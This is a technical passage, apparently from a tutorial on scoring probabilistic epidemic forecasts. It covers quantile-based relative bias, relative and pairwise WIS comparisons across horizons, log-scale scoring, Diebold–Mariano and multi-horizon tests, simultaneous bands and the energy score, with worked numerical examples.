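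With a set of quantiles, F(y) is known only approximately. The function *bias_quantile* in scoringutils uses these rules:

- If the outcome is below the median, the bias is 1 minus twice the highest level whose quantile is at or below the outcome.
- If the outcome is above the median, the bias is 1 minus twice the lowest level whose quantile is at or above the outcome.
- If the outcome equals the median, the bias is 0.

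The forecast used earlier to illustrate the WIS had quantiles of 90, 98, 105, 115 and 130 at the levels 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Outcome | Level used | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 92 | 10% | 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 |
| 100 | 25% | 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 105 | 50% | 0 |
| 110 | 75% | 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5 |
| 120 | 90% | 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8 |
| 140 | 100% | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 |

When an outcome falls outside the outermost interval, as 80 or 140 would here, the function adds a quantile of minus infinity at level 0% and one of plus infinity at level 100%. The bias is then exactly 1 if the outcome is below the interval and −1 if it is above, however far outside it lies. For example, outcomes of 131 and 13,000 both get −1.

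By the same rules, the three forecasters in the coverage section have average biases of 0.02 (A), −0.43 (B) and exactly 0 (C). B's negative bias confirms that B's forecasts were too low. C's bias is 0 despite her narrow distributions because her misses fell equally on both sides.

If a team doesn't report a median, the function estimates one from the two innermost quantiles. Without its median, the forecast in the table would get an estimated median of (98 + 115)/2 = 106.5 instead of 105. For an outcome of 106, the forecast's bias would then be 0.5 instead of −0.5, so it is better to require a median from every team.

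The quantile version can also mislead when counts are very low. The forecast with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for zero, one and two cases has a median of 0. If no cases occur, the quantile bias is 0 because the outcome equals the median, whereas the count formula gives 0.4. With the same five levels, one case gives −0.5 and two cases give −1, so a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would average −0.25. For places with only a few cases a week, computing bias from samples or from the full set of probabilities is safer.

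### Relative bias, the parts of the WIS and the mean error

Two other common ways to see the direction of bias are to compare the overprediction and underprediction parts of the WIS and to compute the *mean error*, the average of the forecast minus the outcome. For forecasts in quantile form, the mean error usually uses the median. The WIS parts and the mean error are in the units of the target, such as admissions, whereas relative bias has no units.

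Suppose a forecaster issues the forecast in the table above for ten weeks in a row. In nine of those weeks there are 100 admissions, and in the other there are 205.

| Measure | Each of the nine weeks | Week of the surge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias | 0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Error of the median | 5 | −100 | −5.5 |
| Overprediction part of the WIS | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Underprediction part of the WIS | 0 | 86 | 8.6 |

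The forecasts were too high according to relative bias but too low according to the mean error and the WIS components. Relative bias shows what usually happened, because the surge cannot score below −1 however large the error. The mean error and the WIS components show where most of the missed admissions were. Relative bias would therefore be more useful for adjusting the weekly forecast, and the other measures for planning beds for a surge. Bosse and colleagues call relative bias more robust but harder to interpret, and say that the choice depends on the application.

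The measures can also give conflicting results when the forecast is perfect. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 and a median of 69, and the forecaster knows this. Her average relative bias is 0, but the mean error of her median is −31 because a few very high outcomes raise the mean well above the median. If she reports the whole distribution, her expected CRPS is 50, of which 19.3 is dispersion, 5.7 is overprediction and 25.0 is underprediction.

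For this reason, Bosse and colleagues warn against reading a high value of either part as systematic bias. Raising the forecaster's forecasts because of these figures would make them worse. The mean error of her predictive mean would be 0, so the mean is the right number to use for the mean error of skewed forecasts, but forecasts in quantile form do not include it.

In example forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe from 2021, Bosse and colleagues found that relative bias correlated only weakly with the overprediction (0.22) and underprediction (−0.35) parts of the WIS. Overprediction had a correlation of 0.94 with the total score. These results are probably due to the data mixing cases with deaths. Case numbers are much larger, so a large overprediction penalty mostly reflects the size of the numbers being forecast.

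The mean error also depends on scale, and the usual remedy is a percentage error. *Additive Bias, Multiplicative Bias and Percent Bias*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, gives the example of three rivers with average flows of 5, 25 and 50 cubic metres per second. A mean error of 1 is a percent bias of 20%, 4% and 2% respectively. The tutorial also covers multiplicative bias, the mean forecast divided by the mean outcome, which is infinite if every outcome was zero and the forecasts were not. Relative bias avoids both problems because it depends only on where the outcome falls within the forecast distribution, so taking the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome doesn't change it.

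### What bias hides

Relative bias depends on the width of the forecast as well as on how far off-centre it is. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s. Her expected bias is

2 × Φ(d / √(1 + s²)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the chance that a random draw from the forecast is above the outcome minus the chance that it is below it. The table shows the result if the forecast is centred 0.5 too high.

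| Forecast standard deviation | Mean error | Expected relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The forecasts are equally off-centre in each row, but a forecaster whose spread is too wide appears less than half as biased as one with the right spread. A small relative bias can therefore mean that the forecasts were well centred or that they were very wide, and the mean error distinguishes the two cases.

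These figures are for complete distributions. With the five quantiles used above, the value for the correct standard deviation would be 0.32 instead of 0.28, because the quantile rules move every outcome to the next reported level away from the median. Evaluators should therefore compare relative bias only between forecasts with the same quantile levels, as with the WIS.

Opposite errors cancel in the average bias, as they do in a PIT histogram. For example, a "no change" forecast is too low while an epidemic grows and too high while it declines, so its average bias over a whole wave can be near zero. Averaging the bias separately for weeks after a rise and weeks after a fall would show both errors.

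Bias is not a proper score, and a forecaster can get a good value without forecasting well. If she reports a distribution so wide that F(y) is close to 0.5 whatever happens, her bias will be near zero every week. An ideal forecaster's bias will be at least 0.8 in absolute value a fifth of the time, so ranking forecasters by the average absolute value of their weekly bias would put the vague forecaster first. A forecaster who has been too high for half a season could also bring her average bias back to zero by deliberately forecasting too low for the other half.

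Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, estimated recent norovirus cases in England before all the test reports had arrived. They reported bias alongside the WIS, the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals and the absolute error of the median, each by the number of days since the case. They describe bias as penalising forecasts more when the outcome is further from the median. This is accurate for the formula, but a single bias of −0.8 is not a fault, and only persistent bias in one direction is evidence of a fault. Their baseline repeated the previous week's count and set every quantile to that number. The bias of such a forecast can only be 1, 0 or −1, so its average is the share of outcomes below the forecast minus the share above it.

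Average bias also varies by chance. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, individual bias values have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average of 24 independent forecasts has a standard error of 0.12. The standard error is larger at longer horizons because the forecasts overlap. In the simple case from the coverage section, where independent weekly surprises add up, it is about 0.23 for 24 four-week forecasts. An average bias of 0.3 over one season is therefore good evidence of systematic bias at one week ahead but weak evidence at four weeks.

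### Checking the sign

Sign conventions for bias differ often enough to be worth checking every time. In scoringutils, a positive bias means the forecast was too high. The mean error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so it follows the same convention, but some authors subtract the forecast from the outcome.

*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether wastewater data improve forecasts of hospital admissions, swaps the labels of the WIS penalties for overprediction and underprediction, as does *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models*. The labels are easy to confuse because they describe the forecast, so an outcome below the interval counts as overprediction.

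A quick way to check the sign of the bias and the labels of the penalties is to score a forecast with a median of 100 and an 80% interval from 90 to 110 against an outcome of 50. The software should report a bias of 1, a positive overprediction penalty and no underprediction penalty.

### Why bias often grows with the horizon

If a forecaster gets the growth rate wrong, the error compounds with each week of the forecast. Suppose there are 100 admissions this week and she expects growth of 20% a week, but the true rate is 10%. Her forecast for next week is 120 and the actual number is 110, so she is 9% too high. Her forecast for four weeks ahead is 207 and the actual number is 146, so she is 42% too high.

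Uncertainty also grows with the horizon, so relative bias increases only if the error of the median grows faster than the spread. The table compares two forecasters when each week adds an independent, normally distributed random change with a standard deviation of 1. Both report the right spread. The first starts from a count that is 0.5 too high, so its median is 0.5 too high at every horizon. The second overestimates growth, so its median is too high by a further 0.5 each week.

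| Horizon | Bias with a wrong starting point | Bias with a wrong trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 weeks | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 weeks | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 4 weeks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The two forecasters look the same at one week. At longer horizons, the effect of the wrong starting point shrinks relative to the ordinary uncertainty, while the effect of the wrong trend grows. Plotting bias against the horizon can therefore suggest what to fix. A bias that fades may come from the latest data, for example incomplete reporting, and a bias that builds up may come from the assumed growth.

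Funk and colleagues found that their forecasts of weekly Ebola cases in the Western Area of Sierra Leone in 2014 and 2015 were too high one week ahead and increasingly so at longer horizons. They attribute this to their model having no trend in transmission while transmission fell throughout the epidemic. They estimate that the average number of people each patient infected fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 in early February 2015. When transmission is falling, a model that carries forward the latest rate will forecast too many cases, and the excess multiplies with each generation of infections.

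Their other reason is that the model used the logarithm of the transmission rate to keep the rate positive, which made very high values possible. This long upper tail probably affects relative bias less than it affects the mean error of the predictive mean. If a distribution is right on the logarithmic scale, its relative bias is also zero on the original scale, however long the tail. The missing trend therefore seems the better explanation.

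Most forecasts made during that epidemic were too high. The best known, from the summer of 2014, projected that there might be 1.4 million cases by early 2015, while the three most affected countries reported almost 30,000 in the whole epidemic. The projection assumed that growth would continue without further intervention, and Funk and colleagues note that others later credited it with helping to trigger the international response. Counting such a projection as a biased forecast means comparing it with an outcome under conditions it did not assume.

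## Comparing forecasters across horizons

The simplest comparison is a table of each forecaster's mean score at each horizon, calculated only on targets that all of them forecast. The table below includes a baseline and forecasters A and B from the first section, whose ranking depended on the horizon. The penalties given there for A and B are used here as mean WIS values.

| Horizon | A | B | Baseline | A ÷ baseline | B ÷ baseline |
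|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 weeks | 18 | 24 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 3 weeks | 36 | 42 | 70 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 4 weeks | 90 | 66 | 110 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 38 | 36 | 60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

There is no overall winner until someone decides how much the fourth week matters.

A table by horizon also lets us check each forecaster separately. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) uses the fact that an optimal forecaster's expected quantile score cannot fall as the horizon grows. Two weeks before a date, she knows everything she knew three weeks before it, so she could always repeat her earlier forecast. If her mean WIS for the same target weeks is lower at three weeks than at two, either she is not making full use of her information at two weeks or the difference is due to chance.

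Some sets of forecasts cover too many horizons to give each its own table row. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, study forecasts of a calendar year's GDP growth, which institutions publish on irregular dates. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts at 525 different lead times between 0 and 104 weeks, or about 2.5 per lead time. With so few, neighbouring lead times have to be grouped, which distorts the comparison least where difficulty changes slowly with lead time. In their model of GDP forecasting, the typical error is almost constant below 10 weeks and above 80, and rises steeply between 20 and 70.

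### Choosing weights for an average

If a single number is necessary, a weighted average of the scores at each horizon is still a proper score, provided the weights are fixed in advance and not negative. An honest report minimizes the expected score at each horizon, so it also minimizes the expected weighted average. If a horizon has zero weight, the forecaster has no incentive to forecast it honestly or carefully.

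The weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each week's absolute error by that week's admissions, to emphasize the weeks that mattered most. A forecaster who reports a single number expects 100 admissions with a probability of 60% and 200 with a probability of 40%. Reporting her median, 100, minimizes her expected absolute error. But her expected weighted error is 0.4 × 200 × 100 = 8,000 if she reports 100 and 0.6 × 100 × 100 = 6,000 if she reports 200, so she does better by exaggerating. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that scaling forecasts by the later observed value can make a score improper for a closely related reason.

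Long horizons and large places dominate a plain mean, as in the earlier examples. The four-week forecasts produce 59% of A's total. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would reverse the order of the two forecasters, giving A an average of 24.8 and B 27.0. The weights should therefore depend on how the forecast will be used. The hospital with the two-week rota, for example, could put all the weight on that horizon. An evaluator with no particular user in mind can publish the table and let readers choose the weights.

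### Scores relative to a baseline

The last two columns of the table show each mean score divided by the baseline's mean score at the same horizon. This ratio is the simplest form of *relative WIS*, and a value below 1 means a better score than the baseline's. It partly adjusts for the difficulty that all forecasters share at long horizons, so it is easy to see that A loses its advantage as lead time increases.

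The ranking of A and B depends on how relative WIS is averaged over horizons. Dividing the overall means gives 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B, while averaging the four ratios gives 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B. The first result depends mostly on the fourth week, while the second weights every horizon equally. Both methods are defensible, but a paper that reports "relative WIS over all horizons" should state which one it used.

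Averaging the ratios of individual weeks is much riskier than taking the ratio of the mean scores. If a forecaster scores 4 and 20 in two weeks when the baseline scores 1 and 40, the ratio of the means is 24/41 = 0.59, but the mean of the ratios is (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25. The second figure is high because the baseline happened to be almost exactly right in the first week.

Dividing a score by the baseline's score can also make it improper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a function of the outcome to it, doesn't change the best report. Once the baseline's forecast is fixed, its score depends only on the outcome, so subtracting it keeps a proper score proper. Dividing by it gives more weight to outcomes near the baseline's forecast, which can change the best report.

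Suppose the baseline forecasts 100 admissions, and a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of 102 and a 60% chance of 120. Reporting her median, 120, gives an expected absolute error of 7.2, compared with 10.8 for reporting 102. But if the evaluator divides her error by the baseline's, the expected ratio is 3.6 for reporting 120 and 0.54 for reporting 102, so she scores better by reporting a number close to the baseline than by reporting her median.

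The problem shrinks quickly if the evaluator divides total errors instead of single ones. Over ten independent weeks of this kind, the expected ratio is 0.65 for the honest report and 0.83 for the false one. This is consistent with Bosse and colleagues' view that such ratios are strictly speaking improper, but their use is established and largely unproblematic. An evaluator should still avoid them when each horizon has only a handful of forecasts.

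### The pairwise tournament

When forecasters have covered different weeks, their mean scores are not comparable, and neither are the ratios of those means to the baseline's overall mean. Epidemic forecasting hubs commonly use a tournament of pairs instead, a method that the scoringutils paper by Bosse and colleagues credits to the study published as Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. It has three steps:

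1. For each pair of forecasters, divide one's mean WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made.
2. For each forecaster, take the geometric mean of her ratios. With three forecasters this is the cube root of their product, if one counts her ratio with herself, which is 1.
3. Divide each result by the baseline's.

A ratio and its inverse cancel out in a geometric mean. If a forecaster has half the score of one rival and twice the score of another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, whereas their ordinary mean is 1.25.

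We return to the earlier example of skipped weeks, renaming the forecasters C and D. C has a WIS of 10 in each of seven easy weeks and 50 in each of three hard weeks. D has a WIS of 12 in each easy week and skips the hard weeks, in each of which she would have had 60. The baseline has a WIS of 20 in each easy week and 80 in each hard week.

| | Ratio to C | Ratio to D | Ratio to baseline | Geometric mean | Scaled to baseline |
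|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| D | 1.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Baseline | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |

D ranks first on the raw means, but the tournament correctly ranks C first. The tournament still scores D too favourably, because it assumes that her ratios in the weeks she skipped would have been like those in the weeks she covered. If she had made all ten forecasts, the scaled values would have been 0.58 for C and 0.69 for D. When no forecasts are missing, the scaled value is the ratio of the two mean scores.

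Each forecaster's result in the tournament also depends on who else takes part. C's value changes from 0.58 to 0.55 only because D entered and skipped weeks. The scoringutils paper advises including only forecasters who have made at least 50% of the forecasts, so that every pair has some in common. An evaluator can keep the horizons separate by running one tournament for each.

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* used the method because its combined forecasts were not all available on the same dates, and those available mostly in quiet periods would otherwise have had lower scores. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* used relative WIS to compare accuracy between places and ordinary WIS to track it over time.

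A few enormous errors can still distort a ratio of scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) reports relative WIS for systems that use language models to forecast news events, mostly a day ahead. One system, MiroFlow, had values between 0.85 and 0.96 with three of the language models and 4.15 with the fourth. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was only slightly lower with the fourth model. A few wildly wrong numerical answers would produce this pattern, and a median or a plot of the individual scores would show whether they did.

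### One scale factor per series

Forecasting competitions need to average over series in different units, such as sales in dollars and populations in millions. The M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, used the *mean scaled interval score* (MSIS) for its 95% intervals:

MSIS = (average interval score over all horizons) / (average absolute seasonal change in the past data).

The seasonal change is the difference between a value and the one a season earlier, such as the same month of the previous year. For data without a season, it is the change from the previous value. The scale uses only data from before the forecast origin, so it is a positive constant for the forecaster and the score remains proper.

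Each series has only one scale, so dividing by it doesn't remove the growth of scores with lead time. In the invented submission of 7 January, the 80% intervals were 41, 73, 112 and 151 admissions wide. If admissions had changed by an average of 10 a week in the past, the scaled widths would be 4.1, 7.3, 11.2 and 15.1. The fourth week accounts for 40% of the total width before and after scaling. To remove the growth, an evaluator could use a separate scale for each horizon, such as the average absolute change over four weeks for the four-week forecasts.

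The scale also depends on how much the series changed in the past data. If those data covered a quiet summer when admissions changed by 2 a week, the one-week interval would have a scaled width of 20.5 instead of 4.1, and the region would dominate the average over regions. A series that had never changed would have a scale of zero, so its scores could not be scaled.

Ranking the forecasters on each series and averaging the ranks avoids the choice of scale but introduces a worse problem. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) shows that when scores are skewed, a wrong model can have a better mean rank than the true one. For example, suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and one forecaster reports the correct 80% interval while another reports one half as wide. The narrow interval has the better interval score whenever the outcome is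 within 0.77 of the centre, which happens 56% of the time. On single forecasts, the overconfident forecaster therefore has a better mean rank than the ideal forecaster (1.44 against 1.56), despite a worse expected score (4.44 against 3.51). Mean ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores, so they don't reflect the large penalties that overconfident forecasters receive when outcomes fall far outside their intervals.

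### Scoring on the log scale

Another option is to take the logarithm of every quantile and every outcome before computing the WIS. The logarithm preserves order, so the quantiles of the log forecast are the logs of the original quantiles. Bosse and colleagues give three reasons for doing this with epidemic forecasts.

First, the score measures relative error on the log scale. The forecast in the earlier WIS example, which had a median of 105, scored 24.3 on the natural scale for an outcome of 140 and 19.5 for an outcome of 80. On the log scale it scores 0.20 and 0.21. The order reverses because a median 25 above an outcome of 80 is a larger relative error than one 35 below an outcome of 140.

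Second, the log score measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate, which epidemic models often try to estimate. Suppose there are 100 admissions now and the number doesn't change. If one forecaster predicts exponential growth at a rate of 0.1 a week and another predicts exponential decline at the same rate, their growth rates are equally wrong.

| Horizon | Error of the forecaster who expects growth | Error of the forecaster who expects decline | Error of either on the log scale |
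|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 weeks | 22.1 | 18.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 weeks | 35.0 | 25.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 weeks | 49.2 | 33.0 | 0.4 |

At four weeks, the forecaster who expects decline has a third less error on the natural scale, but the two forecasters have equal error on the log scale. The log error is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed, so it still grows with the horizon, and errors at different horizons are still not comparable.

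Scoring on the log scale can give large and small places similar weight. An ideal forecaster with a normal distribution has an expected CRPS of about 0.56 times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is always 20% of the expected count, the CRPS is about 5.6 in a place with 50 expected cases and 564 in a place with 5,000. On the log scale, it is about 0.11 in both.

Bosse and colleagues tested whether real forecasts behave like this by regressing the logarithm of the WIS on the logarithm of the forecast median in data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A slope of 1 would mean that scores grow in proportion to the counts and that the logarithm is the right correction, while 0.5 would favour the square root. The slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89 for cases and deaths at all four horizons, so the logarithm slightly overcorrects and gives small places somewhat higher scores.

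One study compared seven models in 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022, using scores on the natural and log scales. For individual forecasts, the models ranked in mostly the same order on both scales, but their rankings by average score differed noticeably. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both. The ILM-EKF model did better on the log scale, which penalizes overshooting less. The hub's baseline did worse on the log scale because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. The two scales agreed less at longer horizons.

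On the natural scale, the worst scores come from forecasting further growth after the peak, when the numbers are large. On the log scale, missing the start of a wave worsens the score about as much as forecasting growth past the peak. Which error matters more depends on the user. For example, a health official deciding when to reopen a ward may care most about the start.

There are several objections to the method:

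- The logarithm of zero does not exist, so one has to add a constant to every number, and the constant affects the result. Bosse and colleagues added 1. When they tried 0.001, the smallest countries got the most weight, and with very large constants the weights were like those on the natural scale.
- Intervals that include zero become very wide. With a constant of 1, an interval from 0 to 10 cases has a log width of 2.4, six times that of an interval from 1,000 to 1,500. With a constant of 10, its width is 0.7.
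- Places with few cases may get more attention than they deserve, if one accepts the earlier argument of Bracher and colleagues for letting large counts dominate.

Forecasts and observations have to be log-transformed before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the scores makes them improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the correct spread was 1, a forecaster minimized the expected log of the CRPS by reporting a spread of 0.9, so the score rewarded overconfidence.

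The logarithmic score, which is different from a score on the log scale, does not require a choice of scale. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that changing the scale never changes which of two forecasts has the better logarithmic score, but it can change which has the better CRPS. Du gives this as one reason to always report the logarithmic score. This is good advice for complete distributions, but it doesn't help with hub forecasts, which consist of quantiles.

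Some evaluations of language models, such as *QuantSightBench*, also use log-scale scores. Under its *mean log interval score* for 90% intervals, an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end has a penalty of 0.69, and missing the outcome by a factor of two adds 13.9. Several models had unusually poor scores on questions with answers between 0 and 1. *QuantSightBench* attributes this to the need to reason about proportions, but the log scale probably contributes, since overestimating a 1% answer by one percentage point is an error of a factor of two.

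Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring on both scales. If two forecasters rank in the same order on both, the choice of scale does not matter for that comparison. If the order differs, plotting the scores by date will usually show which weeks cause the difference.

### Testing a difference at one horizon

A difference between two mean scores may be due to chance. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, uses the difference d between the two forecasters' scores at each origin. For n origins and horizon h, the statistic is

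t = √n × (mean of d) / σ, where σ² = γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + … + γ(h − 1)].

Here γ(0) is the variance of the differences and γ(k) is the covariance between differences k origins apart. If the forecasters are equally good, t follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of ideal h-step forecasts depend on each other only up to that lag, as forecasts further apart don't overlap. *Forecasting* (2020), an overview of the field, notes that the test needs few assumptions. It works with many kinds of score and with non-normal errors, but it assumes the differences have a stable mean and stable covariances.

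Suppose A's four-week WIS is 5 lower than B's on average over 24 weeks, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the overlap gives a t of −2.45 and a p-value of 0.014, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better. If differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.15, then σ² is 3.2 times as large, t is −1.37 and the p-value is 0.17, which is weak evidence.

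The covariances are estimated from the same 24 weeks, and their sum can make σ² negative. Most software therefore gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, as in the widely used Newey–West estimator. With so few weeks, the test also tends to reject too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying t by a correction factor. For 24 origins and a horizon of four, the factor is 0.85, which would change t from −1.37 to −1.17.

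Forecasts made on the same date for several places should count as one observation. The scoringutils software can compute p-values for the pairwise tournament with a permutation test or a rank test, but Bosse and colleagues warn that both tests assume independent forecasts and so find too many significant differences. They suggest averaging the scores over all forecasts made on the same date before testing. With 50 states and 24 weeks, the sample size is then 24, not 1,200.

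The test compares averages over the whole period, so it can miss a forecaster who was better for part of it. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) describes a 2010 test by Giacomini and Rossi that looks for the stretch of time when one forecast was most clearly ahead at a fixed horizon. The paper also proposes its own test, which covers several horizons at once. A rejection in that test means that one forecast was better somewhere, but not necessarily overall.

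### Testing all horizons together

Testing four horizons separately gives chance four opportunities. If two forecasters are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 19%. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, notes that the results can also be incoherent, with one model significantly better at two and five periods ahead and the other at three. He proposes testing the whole set of horizons at once, and defines two ways in which one forecaster can be superior:

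- *Uniform* superiority means a lower expected score at every horizon. The test statistic is the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics for the individual horizons.
- *Average* superiority means a lower weighted average of the expected scores. The test is a Diebold–Mariano test on the weighted average, so the evaluator has to choose weights.

In the table at the start, neither A nor B is better at every horizon. B is better on average when the horizons are weighted equally, and A is better with the declining weights used earlier.

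Quaedvlieg set the threshold for the uniform test by simulating two forecasters who are equally good at every horizon. The smallest of several statistics is then usually negative, so the threshold is low. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) proved in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* that this is a mistake. The test is supposed to avoid declaring forecaster A superior unless she is better at every horizon, so the difficult case is one where she is much better at most horizons and only equal at one.

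With four independent horizons, Quaedvlieg's method would give a threshold of about 0.07. If A is far better at three horizons and equal to B at the fourth, the smallest statistic almost always comes from the fourth. It exceeds 0.07 by chance 47% of the time, so the test wrongly finds A better at every horizon far more often than the intended 5%. Correlation between horizons reduces this error, but Monschang and colleagues included correlation in their simulations and still found a severe error that grew with the number of horizons.

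The correct threshold is the ordinary one-sided value of 1.645. The smallest statistic exceeds it only if all of them do, so the corrected test requires a significant result at every horizon separately, with no further adjustment for the number of tests. Monschang and colleagues repeated part of Quaedvlieg's comparison of two ways of forecasting US economic series up to 24 months ahead. Quaedvlieg had found significant uniform superiority for two of the series at every maximum horizon. With the correct threshold, the result held only when the comparison stopped at two months.

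The corrected test will rarely distinguish between forecasters with similar performance. The average test is more useful for most evaluations, provided the weights are fixed in advance. Both tests need long records. Quaedvlieg's simulations used at least 250 periods, which is almost five years of weekly forecasts. Data from a single epidemic season will support little more than a block bootstrap interval for the difference at each horizon.

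### Whether the whole path stays inside its intervals

Scores computed separately at each horizon don't measure how errors at different horizons are related. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals have exactly the right coverage at each of four horizons. The share of submissions in which all four outcomes fall inside their intervals still depends on whether the misses tend to occur in the same submissions.

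| How the misses are related | All four outcomes inside |
|---|---|
| No submission has more than one miss | 60% |
| Misses are independent | 66% |
| Independent weekly surprises add up | 77% |
| A submission misses at all four horizons or none | 90% |

The third row is the simple case from the coverage section, where the forecaster knows the distribution of the surprises. Each of her 90% intervals has the correct coverage, but a reader who expects the epidemic curve to stay inside the whole shaded region of her chart will be wrong in 23% of weeks.

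A *simultaneous band* is a set of ranges that contains the whole path with a stated probability. In the simple case, a 90% band extends 2.07 standard deviations on each side of the forecast at every horizon, compared with 1.64 for the separate intervals, so it is 26% wider. If the relation between the horizons is unknown, a 97.5% interval at each of the four horizons gives at least 90% coverage of the path, because the chances of missing add up to at most 10%. Hub submissions include 98% intervals, and four of these together contain the whole path at least 92% of the time if each is calibrated.

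A narrower band requires *sample paths*, simulated four-week trajectories from the forecaster's model. The band comes from widening the intervals at all horizons by a common factor until 90% of the sample paths lie entirely inside. An evaluator can check the band like an interval, by counting the submissions in which the whole observed path stayed inside. Each submission gives only one hit or miss, so the earlier warnings about small samples apply.

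Quantile forecasts for separate horizons do not determine the distribution of the total across those horizons. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 admissions in each of the next four weeks, with a standard deviation of 20. Her 80% interval for the four-week total is 400 ± 51 if the weeks are independent and 400 ± 103 if they are perfectly correlated. The two forecasts have the same quantiles at every horizon and would get the same WIS, but they imply different needs for staff and supplies. Bosse and colleagues met the same limit when they considered scoring week-to-week growth, which the hubs' quantile format does not allow.

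### The energy score

The usual proper score for whole paths is the *energy score*, which generalises the CRPS. For a forecast distribution F of paths and an observed path y,

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ × E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent random paths from F, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two paths, treated as points with one coordinate per horizon. The first term is the average distance from the forecast paths to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster is not penalized for honest uncertainty. With a single horizon, the formula gives the CRPS.

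Suppose two forecasters each give two equally likely paths for admissions over the next two weeks. The first forecaster's paths are 110 then 120, and 90 then 80. The second's are 110 then 80, and 90 then 120. Both give the same probabilities to the same numbers in each week, so if the outcome is 110 then 120, both have a CRPS of 5 in the first week and 10 in the second.

The energy score is the average distance from the forecast paths to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two paths drawn at random from the forecast, which is 11.2 for both forecasters. The first forecaster's paths are 0 and 44.7 away from the outcome, so her score is 22.4 − 11.2 = 11.2. The second forecaster's paths are 40 and 20 away, so her score is 30 − 11.2 = 18.8. The second forecaster gave no probability to steady growth, and only the energy score penalizes her for it.

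With more realistic forecasts, the differences are smaller. Suppose the outcomes at two horizons follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who has both distributions right but treats the horizons as independent has an expected energy score only 3% worse than the ideal forecaster's. One who has the correlation right but doubles the standard deviations scores 16% worse. A 3% difference would be too small to detect in one season of data. The energy score also gives most weight to the horizon with the largest errors, as a plain mean does, so the same choices about scale apply.

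Scoring a quantity that depends on the path, such as the four-week total or the height of the peak, is often more informative. If a hospital needs one of these, one can calculate it from each sample path and score the resulting distribution with the CRPS. The score is still proper, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) includes this construction. Two forecasters with similar energy scores may differ a good deal on the total or the peak.

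## Reading the three measures together

Each measure can look acceptable while the forecasts have a serious fault, and pooling the horizons makes this more likely. A constructed example shows how this happens. Its true distributions are known, so we can calculate the expected value of each measure exactly.

### Four forecasters and a random walk

Suppose a quantity follows a random walk in which each step adds an independent, normally distributed change with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the change over four steps has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Four forecasters each issue 80% intervals for the change over one step and over four steps, in equal numbers.

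- A knows both distributions and reports the correct intervals, ±1.28 and ±2.56.
- B reports ±1.9 at both horizons.
- C uses the correct widths, but centres her intervals half a standard deviation too high at one step and half a standard deviation too low at four.
- D knows in advance a component that makes up half the variance of each change, for example from a good leading indicator. She centres her interval on it and reports the correct width for the rest.

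The table gives the expected values at one step, at four steps and pooled over both. The bias is calculated from each forecaster's full distribution, which is normal, with the same centre as her interval and a spread that matches the interval's width.

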